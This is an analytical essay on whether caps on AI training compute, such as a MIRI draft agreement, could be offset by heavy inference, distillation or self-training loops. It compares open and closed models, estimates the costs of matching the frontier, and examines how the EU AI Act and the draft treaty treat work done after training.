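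Part of the improvement came from letting models finish. DeepSeek V4 Flash had run out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62. GLM-5.3-flash scored only 0.70 in another run, so Garg and colleagues describe the leading models as level rather than ranking them. The seven closed models did not include GPT-6 Astra or any version of Claude Fable. The result shows that open models can be good enough for a useful defensive job, but it is weak evidence of how far they are from the frontier.

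### Why a capped developer would be further behind

None of these measurements describes a developer under a training cap, because the leading open models come from large training runs. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot has not published K3's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2, with about 1 trillion parameters, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the MIRI cap. Epoch's table has no index score for gpt-oss-20b, which is under the cap, so it gives no lag for models that a capped developer could train.

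An August 2025 estimate comes somewhat closer. Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. But some models that small would still be illegal to train. Qwen3.5-27B fits on such a card in compressed form, and its training probably exceeded the cap.

Open developers may also learn from closed models by training on their answers or using them to grade their own models' work. People loosely call both practices distillation. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has repeatedly traced such efforts to Chinese laboratories, although nobody outside those firms knows how much they helped. Distillation could explain why Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since the second half of 2025. But known methods are also easier to copy than to discover, and developers can optimize for a popular index. If a licensed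 project kept its models to itself, an excluded developer would lose this source of training data.

Finally, the comparisons cover only models that firms have released or announced. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and most customers never got access. Leaving out such a model affects estimates of how long open models will need to catch up with the real frontier, but it doesn't change the backward-looking gap if the open model is too weak to match the omitted one. In July 2026 scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind on the ECI but forecast that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview 11 months after its announcement.

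That forecast now looks too long. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out seven months after the announcement, and the model scores higher on the Progress Index than Claude Fable 5, which is almost level with Mythos Preview on the ECI. This comparison is rough because it combines two different indices.

The comparison may also somewhat understate what a capped developer could achieve. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and a determined developer could build a harness around one or train it further. A capped developer might also have better researchers or data than today's open-model labs. But these advantages would have to make up for a much smaller training run.

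### Weights released before a cap

A cap would not remove existing open models. AISI points out that users can strip a published model's safeguards and pass on copies. An excluded developer could therefore start from Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 instead of its own model. The MIRI draft permits this.

If a regulator wants to keep AI below a fixed level of danger, a training cap may already be too late to prevent some of the harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A training cap adopted after that date would leave this ability publicly available.

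The largest models are harder to use in secret. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored is sixteen H100s, which have 1.28 terabytes of memory at 80 gigabytes each, so it could not hold the whole model at once. A developer would need to compress the model further, keep part of it in slower memory or run it in a declared facility.

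The cap would prevent new open models of this class unless a licensed project published its weights. Today's gap stays at a few months only because developers keep releasing stronger open models. Without a new release, it grows by a day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. If no stronger open model followed and the closed frontier kept advancing, the gap would reach 15 months by the following December.

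The frontier can move a long way in that time. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 159 on the ECI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That 15-point rise in under seven months is almost twice the average gap between open and closed models that Epoch measured in the spring.

Further training can still improve existing weights. Franzen describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. It was 64 days behind the frontier on release, compared with 95 for Kimi K3, so Moonshot narrowed the gap within about three months without pre-training a new model. MIRI's draft would prohibit further training above 10²³ FLOP, and the compute Moonshot used is not public. An excluded developer could also train a smaller model, below the cap, on reasoning generated by a large open model. This would improve the smaller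 model, but the large one would no longer improve through new pre-training.

If the agreement halted large training runs for everyone, as MIRI proposes, measuring the gap in months would become much less meaningful. The difference in ability between the best open and closed models on the day of the halt would remain, and methods applied after training could then widen or narrow it.

### Sorting released models by training compute

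The comparison of open and closed models mixes training compute with many other things. Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* separates models by compute directly. The work was part of a fellowship at MIRI, though the conclusions are Ruiloba Portilla's own. The method has five steps:

1. Collect published test runs from Artificial Analysis, with the score and the total number of tokens generated in each. The four tests are GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long texts.
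2. Look up each model's estimated training compute, mostly in Epoch AI's database.
3. Sort the runs into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, between 10²² and 10²⁷ FLOP.
4. Divide the runs on each test into eight bands by tokens generated, and average the ten highest scores in each combination of bands.
5. Draw a curve for each band of training compute, showing how the average score changes with the number of tokens.

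Scores level off as token use rises, both across all models and within each half-year of releases, although newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not have the highest score. Ruiloba Portilla reports no consistent change in how much each extra token adds to the score.

These plateaus appear in comparisons across different models, so they don't prove that any particular model had stopped benefiting from more tokens. A weak model may produce many tokens because it can't solve the problem, which would lower the average score among the models that use the most tokens. On AIME 2025, any curve must also flatten as scores approach 100 percent. The plateaus are still evidence against the idea that developers have found a way to keep raising ability through longer reasoning alone.

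Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. In the long-text test, which gives the result closest to the MIRI cap, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to reach the same score as models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer under the cap could therefore match some results from models just above it by using more tokens, as long as the larger models used few tokens and the developer's own model was still improving with more.

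### How much inference replaces a tenfold cut in training

Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate of 1.4 comes from the points where two of the GPQA Diamond curves cross 70 percent. The token counts there, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of 14, which is only 1.16 orders of magnitude. A rate of 1.4 would require 2.8 million tokens instead of 1.6 million. Someone may have mistaken the factor of 14 for an exponent of 1.4.

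The corrected rate of 1.16, down from 1.4, makes inference a slightly better substitute for training. Both rates fall within the range of 1 to 2 that Ruiloba Portilla takes from Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 estimates. Replacing three orders of magnitude of training, as in Ord's example, would take about 3,000 times the inference at 1.16 and about 16,000 times at 1.4. Neither estimate is realistic if the model plateaus first.

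The rate's second decimal place means little because the compute bands are half an order of magnitude wide. Models in two bands that start a factor of ten apart can differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. The same token counts would give a rate of 2.3 at the smallest difference and 0.8 at the largest.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, because larger models use more operations per token. If developers had increased model size and data equally, the models with ten times the training compute would have about three times as many active parameters. Generating 14 times as many tokens with the smaller models would then take only about 4.5 times as much compute, or 0.66 orders of magnitude more. Many recent models don't follow that pattern, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

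### What the comparison cannot separate

Release date is the most serious confounder. Epoch's index gives the original GPT-4 of March 2023 a score of 126, with training compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 with about a quarter of the compute. Better methods and data far outweighed the difference in compute. The bands therefore overstate the advantage of training compute if the models in a high band are mostly new, and understate it if they are mostly old. Ruiloba Portilla had too few runs to group them by training compute, tokens and release date at once.

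The gpt-oss pair avoids this problem because both models came out on the same day, and the larger one still scored higher at every token budget. The direction of the main finding is therefore fairly reliable, though the exchange rate is not.

Training compute is an estimate for most closed models, and an error as large as Epoch allows for GPT-5 could move a model by three bands. Random errors mix strong and weak models within a band and make the bands look more alike than they are, so they probably hide some of the benefit of training. The curves also leave out most of the leading closed models since GPT-5, for which Epoch has no estimate.

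Averaging the ten best runs also favors bands with more runs, so popular model sizes and token budgets will tend to look better than they should. Suppose scores in two bands are spread evenly between 40 and 80 percent, but one band has ten runs and the other has forty. The top ten average about 60 percent in the first band and 75 percent in the second, even though the models are equally good.

The data also contain no repeated sampling. In each run, the model answers the test once at a given reasoning setting, so the plateaus show the limits of longer reasoning, not of inference compute in general. Ruiloba Portilla names sampling and filtering as a subject for further study. With thousands of attempts, a developer might exceed these plateaus on tasks with a reliable check, like the olympiad programs of Samadi and colleagues, but most of the questions in these four tests have no such check.

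## What it would cost a capped developer to match the frontier

Suppose a developer has a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI cap, and wants to match a licensed project's model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The larger figure is about twice that of the largest training run Epoch AI lists, xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Exchange rates taken from released models are 1.16 to 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute. At those rates, closing the thousandfold gap takes roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times the usual inference compute on every task.

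### From a factor to a price

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* lists Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, at $4.00 per million output tokens and guesses that Moonshot sells it close to cost. The original Kimi K2 used about three times the training compute that the cap allows, so a model the developer could lawfully train would probably be smaller and somewhat cheaper per token. The table applies the Kimi price to an answer that normally takes 10,000 tokens.

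| | Usual inference | 3,000 times | 16,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 10,000 | 30 million | 160 million |
| Cost of one task | $0.04 | $120 | $640 |
| Cost of a million tasks | $40,000 | $120 million | $640 million |
| Time for one task, in a single stream | 5 minutes | 10 days | 53 days |

The times assume 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed that Epoch thinks users will accept. They apply only if the tokens must be generated one after another. Thousands of separate attempts could run in parallel and finish in about five minutes, if the developer can rent enough chips.

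Agents cost more because they repeatedly reread their own history. Based on Epoch's figures for coding agents, with 25 input tokens for every output token, Kimi K2.6 costs about $12 per million output tokens, including the cost of the input. If an agent normally writes 50,000 tokens on a task, the cost of that task rises from 60 cents to between $1,800 and $9,600.

All of this assumes that the licensed project runs its model with the usual amount of inference. If the project uses a hundred times as much on a task, the capped developer's bill also grows a hundredfold, to between $12,000 and $64,000 for the 10,000-token answer.

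### Why the money may not buy the result

The calculation applies the exchange rate across three orders of magnitude of training compute, but Ruiloba Portilla measured it over only about one. Three orders of magnitude is also the top of the range that Villalobos and Atkinson thought a combination of techniques could replace. If the gains ran out after two, the developer would have spent $8 to $25 per task, would still be a factor of ten behind in training compute, and would gain very little from spending more.

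METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, defines the cost of a score as the least spending at which a model reaches it. This cost is finite only if the model can reach the score. If a model levels off at 60 percent on a test, for example, no amount of spending will get it to 80 percent.

According to Epoch, leading models such as Claude Opus 4.7 can take in up to a million tokens at once, so 30 million tokens can't form one continuous line of reasoning. The developer has to summarise along the way or make many separate attempts. Long inputs also slow the chips down. Epoch estimates that the same hardware generates about forty times fewer tokens when each request has 128,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, so the flat price in the table is too low for long tasks.

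The extrapolation is most likely to hold where a machine can easily check answers, as with formal proofs, programs that have thorough tests, and attacks on a private copy of software. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that extra inference could replace three orders of magnitude of training compute in these cases, but that each one would take two orders of magnitude more inference. The developer would therefore need a million times the usual inference, or 10 billion tokens, which would cost $40,000 at the Kimi price.

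### One success and a million answers

Almost any organised group could pay $640 for an answer it badly wanted, and many could pay $40,000. Some might not even need to rent chips. With gpt-oss-20b, which probably falls just under the cap, an answer using 16,000 times the normal compute would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. By MIRI's arithmetic, the 16 H100s that its draft leaves unmonitored perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Inference runs far below that speed because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. But even at a hundredth of that speed, the answer would take about two hours, and one using a million times the normal compute would take about five days.

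At the same speed, a million such tasks would take that cluster more than 200 years. To handle a million tasks a day at 3,000 times the usual inference, a company would have to generate about 350 million tokens per second. Epoch estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can generate about 400,000 tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 on short requests. The company would need almost 900 of these racks, or about 4,600 at 16,000 times the usual inference. At Kimi's price, this service would cost between $44 billion and $234 billion a year.

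Customers would have little reason to pay a capped developer for the extra inference. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6, or 30 cents for 10,000 tokens. If that is a fair stand-in for the licensed model's price, the capped developer would have to charge 400 to 2,100 times as much for an answer of the same quality. It could survive commercially only on tasks where the cheap model is good enough without the extra inference.

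But for a buyer with only a few thousand important problems, such as a government or a criminal group with a short list of targets, heavy inference would be much cheaper than training a frontier model, if it worked. MIRI puts the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run at around a million dollars, so a 10²⁷ FLOP run might cost about a billion. The same billion would buy between 1.6 and 8 million of the boosted answers, far more than such a buyer would need.

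The cost of a task matters much less when the result can be reused. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost Epoch's researchers about $1,000 for each version of the browser, which is in the same price range as the boosted tasks. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, Firefox has more than 200 million users, and the web pages the model built could read files on a visitor's computer. An attacker pays for the exploit once and can then use it on many people, whereas a firm that sells software repairs has to solve a new problem for every customer.

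The division between harmful and commercial uses is only approximate. One good chip design can repay a very large inference bill, while a fraud that needs a fresh conversation with each victim costs about as much to run as an ordinary chatbot. Being willing to pay doesn't guarantee a result either. Epoch's researchers could not repeat the Firefox attack on Chrome, although they thought better prompting or a stronger model might change that.

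### Ord's case that open weights matter less

In an essay for Forethought, Ord imagines that training stalls at about GPT-4's level while the inference used for each task grows a hundredfold. He finds this fairly reassuring because anyone who steals or downloads the weights would still have to pay the much larger inference bill. They would avoid the cost of training, but that saving wouldn't grow, and it would shrink as training got cheaper.

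Open weights would then be less attractive to ordinary users than an equally capable model that gained its ability through training. They would also spread dangerous abilities less widely, because using a hundred times as much inference per task means the same chips can work on only one hundredth as many tasks at once. Ord adds that the first AI systems able to do a given job as well as a person might cost more than the person's wages, which would give society some time to study them.

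This is a good argument about widespread use. It is much weaker for a single attack, where the user pays the inference bill once.

A developer can also pay for heavy inference once, rather than on every query, by training its model on the resulting answers. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which searched through possible moves. DeepMind trained the program's network to predict the results of the search, so that the next version played better without searching, and then repeated the process with the improved network. A capped developer could buy boosted answers to 100,000 problems for $12 million to $64 million and train its model to produce similar answers at the normal cost. Ruiloba Portilla regards this as a more serious threat to training caps than heavy inference alone, but could not tell from the data on released models whether any company was running such a loop.

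### How fast inference gets cheaper

The usual reply to Ord is that inference won't stay expensive. Ruiloba Portilla cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a median factor of 50 per year, and calculates a median 73-fold fall in the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

More recent work gives smaller figures. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the token price at the time. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted the posted prices of 3,208 models for model quality.

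| Source | Measure | Fall in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's earlier estimate | Token price at a fixed score | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Cost of running the index at a fixed score | Median 73 times |
| Roodman | Lowest cost of reaching a score, since 2023 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score, 2024–2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Token price adjusted for quality | About 2 times |

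The higher figures look doubtful. Token prices don't reflect how many more tokens reasoning models write, and for this reason *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) says that Epoch AI's earlier estimate "isn't ideal evidence". Ruiloba Portilla's result depends heavily on the method. A weighted average gives 32,000 times a year, but this falls to 27 times if one score level is excluded, where OpenAI's very expensive o1 set the starting price.

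The lower figures have problems too. All of them rely on benchmarks, and developers may have trained on some of the questions. When Zhu excluded the benchmarks with signs of such training, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the annual price trend moved by 0.49 log points, two thirds the size of the main result. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because models used more tokens as each token got cheaper.

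Still, if costs kept falling at Roodman's rate, the $640 task would cost $49 after a year and less than $4 after two. That would seriously weaken Ord's argument as it applies to any fixed level of danger. It would be less help to a developer trying to catch the frontier, because the licensed project would also pay less for inference.

### Would prices keep falling under a cap?

Most of the price decline comes from new models, which a cap would restrict. Zhu found that the price of an unchanged model fell by only about 10 percent a year. Gundlach and colleagues found only one price change for an existing proprietary model in their data.

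Gundlach and colleagues also divided the decline by cause. Better hardware lowers costs by about 30 percent a year, and stronger competition accounts for some of the rest. The largest part, about a threefold fall each year, comes from algorithmic progress, which they define broadly to include better training data, training small models on the output of larger ones, and mixture-of-experts designs. A developer must train a model to use any of these.

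If the hardware trend alone continued, the $640 task would still cost about $310 after two years, and offsetting a 3,000-fold increase in inference would take 22 years.

The real slowdown would probably be less severe than that. Developers could still train small models below the cap, using reasoning generated by large open models that already exist. Better serving software would also help a little. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Epoch estimates that this raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2, but thinks most large providers already use it.

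*How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, from Epoch, suggests that there is probably a size below which a model can't be a strong general agent, however its developer trains it. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond, but only 1.7 for the lowest. A plausible explanation is that costs fall fastest soon after a new ability appears, when developers learn to fit it into smaller models. If so, these rapid savings would run out without new frontier models. They could continue if a licensed project kept training, but excluded developers would benefit only if the project sold access or published its methods.

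Stopping large training runs would also free chips for inference. Epoch AI has shown that if α orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace one of training compute, a developer gets the most from its compute by using a share α/(α + 1) for training. For α between 1.16 and 1.4, that share is 54 to 58 percent. Moving all the training compute to inference would give a one-time increase that slightly more than doubles the inference supply. Demand could absorb that quickly. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's capacity to generate tokens grows 3.4 times a year while demand grows about tenfold, and predicts that the price of tokens from large models will rise as a result.

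### Who has the chips

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Nvidia's chips make up more than 60 percent of the total, according to Epoch AI, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. An excluded developer outside the United States would be trying to replace training with inference where there is relatively little hardware for either.

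*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A developer that can't buy new chips would miss most of this improvement.

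Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents could run at once on the chips that projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 would support. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports the estimate as 30 to 60 million agents with Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same chips can therefore run 32 to 63 times as many agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is far less than a factor of 3,000. If a capped model needed as little hardware per agent as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but took 3,000 times the inference to match a frontier agent, all of those chips together could do the work of only about 630,000 frontier agents.

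### The frontier spends more on inference too

Leading developers are also spending more on inference. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score falls. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending on inference. They also note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI puzzles with o3 at its high setting. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month.

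A large team of frontier agents would be very expensive to match. Suppose a licensed project runs 10,000 agents on one problem for 100 hours, and each writes 35 tokens per second continuously. Together they would produce about 126 billion tokens, which would cost $3.8 million at GPT-5.5's price. A capped developer that needed 3,000 to 16,000 times as much inference would have to run 30 to 160 million agents for the same 100 hours. Even at Kimi K2.6's much lower price, their output would cost between $1.5 billion and $8 billion.

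## How training caps treat gains made after training

Most laws let developers use heavy inference by default, because they regulate the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to run it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, a revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice. All three set their thresholds by training compute, and none attaches an obligation to inference.

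The American order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU places extra duties on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but neither is a cap. The MIRI draft would forbid large runs, and its wording is detailed enough to work out which methods of raising capability after training a cap would cover.

### What the MIRI draft counts as training

The draft sets three limits:

| Training compute | Rule |
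|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | The developer needs approval and must accept monitoring |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

To get a training run approved, the developer's government would have to hand over all the training code and give inspectors access to the data before the run starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to agree in writing, and the run could use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s reach in about a week, would not need approval.

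Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, whether it uses gradients or another kind of search. Their examples include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. Prompting a finished model doesn't qualify, because it doesn't change the parameters. The table applies this definition to the methods an excluded developer might use.

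| Method | Is it a training run? | Compute in one example |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning, sampling, harnesses, panels | No | – |
| Averaging the weights of several models | Probably not, since nothing is optimised | Almost none |
| Evolutionary merging | Probably, since it searches for good parameters | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (VIDRAFT's merge) |
| Teaching a model to reason at length | Yes | At most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (s1) |
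| Training a verifier or an orchestrator | Yes | 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (the school mathematics verifier) |
| Training a model briefly on each task | Yes | Depends on the task |

The legal status of merging hardly matters in practice, because every example in the table is at least 400 times too small to need approval. Even the extra training behind Sakana's Japanese parent model would fall below the lowest limit.

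Scher and colleagues deliberately chose not to restrict inference, arguing that inspectors can check whether someone is creating a new model much more easily than they can check what an existing model is doing. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs far faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could slow the connections and still let the chips run existing models. Controls on inference would be more invasive, but Scher and colleagues think they become necessary once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by being run.

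They judged in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They thought the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but warned that this could change and named inference scaling as an early sign. The case for leaving inference unrestricted therefore gets weaker with each stronger model that developers release before a cap.

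### Limits on research

The draft's research rules could restrict gains made after training more than its compute limits do. The article on research covers better training methods for general-purpose AI and more efficient chips, and its commentary adds advances in inference algorithms. If the commentary's broader scope applies, an excluded developer could keep using today's sampling methods and harnesses but could not develop or publish much better ones. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general ability. The rules would probably allow a harness built for one trade but not a new general-purpose search method.

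A research ban seems hard to enforce for harnesses. Scher and colleagues think a ban is workable because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, whom governments could interview and keep track of. But Symbolica's agent for ARC-AGI-2 is only 350 lines of code, and the draft estimates that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

The ban would also apply to the owners of the strongest existing models, so both sides would make slower gains after training and the gap between them would stay roughly the same. If an agreement exempted a licensed project, the gap would grow.

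### How the EU counts modifications

The AI Act imposes duties on developers of large models but doesn't prohibit any training run because of its size. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A model above this threshold normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or make images or video from text, and its developer has lighter duties, such as documentation. The guidelines aren't binding, and they treat compute only as an indicator. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't count as general-purpose if it can do nothing else.

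A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning won't reach, and says the duties cover only the modification even when the threshold is exceeded. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that fixed thresholds apply if the modifier can't know or estimate the original model's training compute.

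A third of gpt-oss-120b's training compute is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 16 times the MIRI draft's limit on further training and more than the draft would allow for a whole new model. However, the one-third threshold is only a presumption. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission judges case by case whether a change is significant. In principle, a modification that uses little compute but has a large effect on capability could count as significant.

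Ord points out that the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models requires their developers to account for inference compute. But this duty applies only to models that the law already treats as a systemic risk, usually because of their training compute, so a smaller model that relies on heavy inference doesn't trigger it.

### Models that learn while they work

Test-time training updates a model's parameters during a task, for instance by training it briefly on the worked examples in a puzzle or on its own successful attempts. This counts as training under the MIRI definition, although the user may see only a model that takes a while to answer.

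Compute limits assume that training ends and leaves a finished model that testers can examine. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers models that never stop learning. Most current language models do not change after release, partly because learning a new task tends to damage older skills. If researchers solve that problem, a model that passed its safety tests could later become unsafe, either because a user fed it harmful data or because it gradually lost its safety training.

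The draft sets its limits per training run, so a regulator would have to decide whether a thousand small updates count as a thousand runs or one. By MIRI's calculation, 16 H100s training a model continuously would reach the draft's limit on further training after about ten weeks. The AI Act refers instead to the cumulative compute used for training, which works much better for models that keep learning.

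### Ord's training loop

Ord's second argument, which the Forethought essay sets out at length, is that a developer might be able to train a model on answers produced with heavy inference, then repeat this many times. Each successor, the same size as the last model, would learn to give the better answers directly. It would then use heavy inference on harder problems to produce training data for the next successor.

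In AlphaGo Zero, the cycle ran as follows:

1. It began with a network that had random parameters and, for any position, estimated the best moves and the likely winner.
2. Two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other. Before every move, each copy consulted the network thousands of times to search through possible continuations.
3. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the winners of the games.
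4. The improved network played the next 25,000 games, and the cycle repeated.

After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, which Ord calculates to be about 1,160 rounds. Its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, was then 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network still rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. The loop had moved a lot of skill into the network, but searching during play still added more than 2,000 points.

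Go is unusually well suited to this method because every game has a definite winner. Language models have something similar in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, but not in most other work. Ord writes that the loop could also fail because it stops improving after a few rounds, takes too long or needs years of engineering. Each successor might also have to be larger than the last, which would be a serious problem for a developer under a cap.

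Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of such a loop in data on released models and found that the preconditions exist. Models have been shrinking by almost half each year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. This trend and the falling price of inference both make large amounts of synthetic data cheaper to produce.

The data contains no example of the loop itself. Ord wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use it successfully for language models. OpenAI reportedly used many runs of o1 to train o3, but that is only one step of a cycle. The s1 model learned from Gemini, which shows that a model can learn reasoning from a stronger one, but not that it can improve itself. The lack of examples is fairly weak evidence against the loop, because developers seldom publish how they make their training data, and public scores wouldn't reveal a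 loop.

Whether a cap would restrict a loop of generating data and training on it depends on whether the law counts the inference that produces the data. Suppose a developer gives gpt-oss-20b 3,000 times the usual inference on 100,000 problems, as in the earlier example. Producing the answers takes about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. Training the model on the finished answers, at 10,000 tokens each, takes a thousandth as much compute.

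Ord says the AI Act counts inference used during training as training compute. The MIRI definition includes repeated self-play, which suggests that its drafters would want to count such inference too. But the definition doesn't mention data that a developer generates first and trains on later. If the draft counted the compute used to generate that data and added up the rounds, the first round would need approval and the fifth would exceed the limit on further training. If it counted only the training step, a round would be far too small to need approval. A treaty meant to stop such loops should explicitly count the compute used to generate the data.

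Ord also warns that European oversight begins only when a developer puts a model on the EU market, so a company could improve its models internally without outsiders knowing. Ansari cites legal work in which Matteo Pistillo concludes that the Act does cover systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how the resulting duties would apply to inference.

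A working loop would threaten a fixed limit on capability more than heavy inference does, since the developer spends the compute once and then has a better model that takes little compute to run and is easy to copy. It is less clear that the loop would help an excluded developer catch up, because a licensed project could run the same loop with a larger model and more chips. Ruiloba Portilla also cites research finding that models below a certain size can't learn rare and complex tasks, however much data they are trained on. If that holds for synthetic data, a small model would stop improving sooner than a large one.

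### Testing the claim in *The Inference Gap*

*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that laws based on training compute have fallen behind the way developers now use models. It makes three criticisms. Developers can reach frontier capability without extra scrutiny by running a model trained below a threshold with a lot of inference compute. Safety tests at one inference budget don't show what the model can do with a larger one. Auditors often can't see a model's reasoning, or can't trust that the reasoning they see produced the answer.

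The evidence for the first criticism is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. R1 was well below the EU's threshold, but it used 3.5 times the compute allowed by the MIRI cap. Its training also included reinforcement learning that taught it to reason, so the result doesn't show what inference alone can add to a finished model. R1 reached o1's level about four months after the first version of o1 came out, by which time OpenAI had announced o3.

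Goemans and colleagues cite a better example, in which a version of Qwen3-4B performed as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting by using a technique called recursive self-aggregation. Qwen3-4B falls just under the MIRI cap, so a developer could lawfully train a model like it. But o3-mini was a small reasoning model from early 2025, weaker than the full o3. And gpt-oss-20b, which is also probably below the cap, did not reach gold in the informatics olympiad even with thousands of attempts.

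The claim holds up reasonably well for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that several leading open models fall below that line, and they are only months behind the frontier, though better training explains much of their success. For a cap of 10²⁴, I know of no result in which a model below the line matched the frontier of its day on a broad range of work. Ansari suggests that a capability which needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough inference. Villalobos and Atkinson thought a hundredfold reduction was possible with a combination of techniques, but nobody has shown it in practice.

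Caparelli Piochi also says that agents make the problem worse, because their total inference compute can far exceed the compute used to train the model. This can be true across all users, but not for a single task. To use as much compute as its training did, gpt-oss-20b would have to process about 76 trillion tokens, or 19 million tasks of the size that Hu and colleagues measured on ProgramBench.

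The criticism of safety testing is much better supported. Changing either the effort setting or the harness has shifted a single model's score so much that a regulator who tested only one configuration could badly misjudge the model.

Goemans and colleagues accept that most of the impressive demonstrations of harnesses used models at or near the frontier, so the underlying model still matters a great deal. They reply that gains made after training let more people reach a dangerous level of capability even if the frontier stays ahead. I find this convincing when the aim is to limit absolute danger, but it doesn't address whether an excluded developer can compete.

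### A margin below the danger level

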